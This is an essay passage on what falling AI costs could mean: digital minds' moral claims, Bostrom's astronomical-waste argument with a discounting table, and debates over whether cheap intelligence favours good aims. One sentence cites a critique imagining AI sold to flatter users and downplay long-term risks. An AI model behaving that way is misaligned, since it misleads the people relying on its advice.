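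For now, hardware that does as much computing as one brain is much too expensive, at the $31 to $3,100 an hour estimated in the previous section. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the cost will fall to $1 an hour in about 9 to 20 years. Much larger improvements are physically possible. A machine as efficient as the brain would need 25 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre could run 40 million of them.

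The weakest step in the argument is the inference that many workers would mean many minds. Employers pay for work, and AI has become cheaper partly because developers removed whatever a task didn't need. Accounting software needs no childhood memories and perhaps no experiences. Competition would then favour specialised tools over Hanson's copied people, and even a trillion copies of such a tool might contain no minds. But work such as running a company may require planning, self-knowledge and an understanding of other people, and nobody knows whether a system can have all of these without having a mind.

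Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), ask what would follow if such systems did have interests, meaning that things could go well or badly for them. A digital mind might need far fewer resources than a person to live equally well, and it might think faster or feel more intensely. On many moral views, a large population of such minds would then have a stronger claim to resources than humans do. Ordinary political rules, such as one vote per mind, would also stop working, because a single program that doubled its copies 33 times would outnumber all living people. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for arrangements under which humans and digital minds could both do very well, which is easier if resources are plentiful.

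Whether any AI system has interests is an open question. A language model can learn to describe feelings from human writing whether or not it has any, so its own reports are weak evidence. Mistakes in either direction could do great harm. People could cause suffering on a huge scale by treating digital minds as tools, or give up resources and political power for nothing by treating tools as minds.

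Weighting copies by the probability that they can suffer doesn't solve the problem. A 1% chance that a trillion copies can suffer counts, in expectation, as much as ten billion suffering beings. But if we decided political questions this way, anyone with enough computers could outvote humanity, even if their copies had only a small chance of being able to suffer.

### How much might be at stake

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, applied the same idea to the whole local supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours:

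minds at one time = number of stars × operations a second per star / operations a second per mind

Bostrom put the number of stars in the supercluster at 10¹³, the computing power that an advanced civilisation could get from each at 10⁴² operations a second, and the computing power needed to run a human mind at 10¹⁷ operations a second. On these figures, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means about 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. Even without digital minds, and with only ten billion people around each star, each second of delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

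Bostrom concludes from this that reducing the risk of extinction should take priority over developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years. If future lives count as much as present ones, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. For someone who accepts his premises, making cheap intelligence safe matters far more than getting it soon. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the term, writers often use the phrase for the loss from never expanding, although Bostrom's title referred to the loss from delay.

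The conclusion depends heavily on how much weight the distant future gets. Bostrom says it holds under some discounting, which means giving later benefits less weight, and the table shows how much discounting is possible before it fails. The table assumes that survival is otherwise nearly certain in the near term and that every year after settlement would be equally good.

| Assumption about the future | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point less risk |
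|---|---|
| It lasts a billion years and every year counts equally | 10 million years |
| Each year counts a millionth less than the one before | 10,000 years |
| Every century brings another 1% risk of extinction | 100 years |
| Each year counts 1% less than the one before | 1 year |

The argument holds only if we discount future welfare very lightly. Many philosophers refuse to discount welfare merely because it comes later, but even they should account for the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy it. A civilisation that faces a 1% risk of extinction every century will last only about 10,000 years on average. To get Bostrom's result, we have to assume that this risk eventually falls almost to zero.

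Another objection is that people often can't tell whether an action raises or lowers the probability of settling the stars. Slowing down AI research might prevent an accident, or it might let a less careful developer take the lead. Bostrom writes that even the slightest effect on this probability would outweigh any effect on the timing. Such enormous stakes make both possibilities more important but don't help us choose between them. The argument still gives a reason to look for actions that clearly raise the probability, such as monitoring for new diseases.

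Philosophers also disagree about whether it is bad if people who could have existed never do. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. Extinction would then be a terrible loss, depriving each living person of an average of 40 years by Bostrom's estimate, but comparable to other great problems such as poverty and disease. Someone with this view might even want technology to develop faster. Bostrom argues that there is at least a 1% chance that some people now alive could live long enough to benefit from settling space, but they would need the medicine to do so before they die.

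A larger future population could also make things worse, if most minds were copies that earned only enough to cover their running costs and their lives were bad. Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living because any civilisation able to settle the stars could surely provide decent conditions, but such a civilisation might not want to.

### Does cheaper intelligence favour better aims?

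Optimists can point to past progress. Bostrom notes in his paper on the vulnerable world that the human population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and that incomes and life expectancy have risen greatly in the past two centuries. Much suffering comes from ignorance and scarcity, and cheap intelligence should reduce both. It might also improve people's aims. The critique of gradual disempowerment suggests that a leader with a truthful AI adviser would be warned if a plan was going to end in disaster.

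Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a 2024 essay that AI should greatly improve health and reduce poverty, but that he saw no strong reason to think it would inherently favour democracy and peace.

Pessimists usually start from the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which Bostrom argued for in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). If so, cheaper intelligence would help poisoners as well as doctors. Even if it helped everyone equally, it might still favour people who want to do harm, because destroying something is often easier than protecting it. Competition could also favour whoever cares most about gaining resources, whatever they want them for.

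The claim that ability and aims are independent is about what is possible, so it doesn't show which aims people will give to AI. People do change their minds when they learn more, but sellers supply what buyers will pay for, which may not be the truth. The same critique describes a world in which companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term risks because they prefer not to hear about them. Truthful advisers would be just as cheap in that world, but few people would choose them.

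Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think both sides exaggerate the speed of change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that its effects will take decades because companies and regulators adapt slowly. They think people can stay in control in the meantime, and that society should prepare to withstand many kinds of failure instead of trying to stop AI from spreading. The median American firm spends very little on AI, which supports their view that businesses adopt it slowly. Their argument is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal can adopt a new tool without reorganising a company or satisfying a regulator.

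Printing is probably the closest precedent for a steep fall in the cost of spreading knowledge. It helped scientists, but as Jedlička notes, it also spread Reformation polemics and plausibly contributed to the wars that followed. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. The price of printing did not determine what people printed, and the price of tokens does not seem to determine what people use AI to produce.

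People can, however, influence which uses come first. Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He would discourage research into easier ways to enrich uranium, for instance, since slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth the risk of making bombs easier to build. The order can matter even if every technology will exist eventually, because a vaccine does much more good before an epidemic than after it. Differential development is harder with AI, because the same model can help to design both a disease and a vaccine, and a fall in its price makes both cheaper. The order then depends mostly on who can use the model first and what they choose to do with it.
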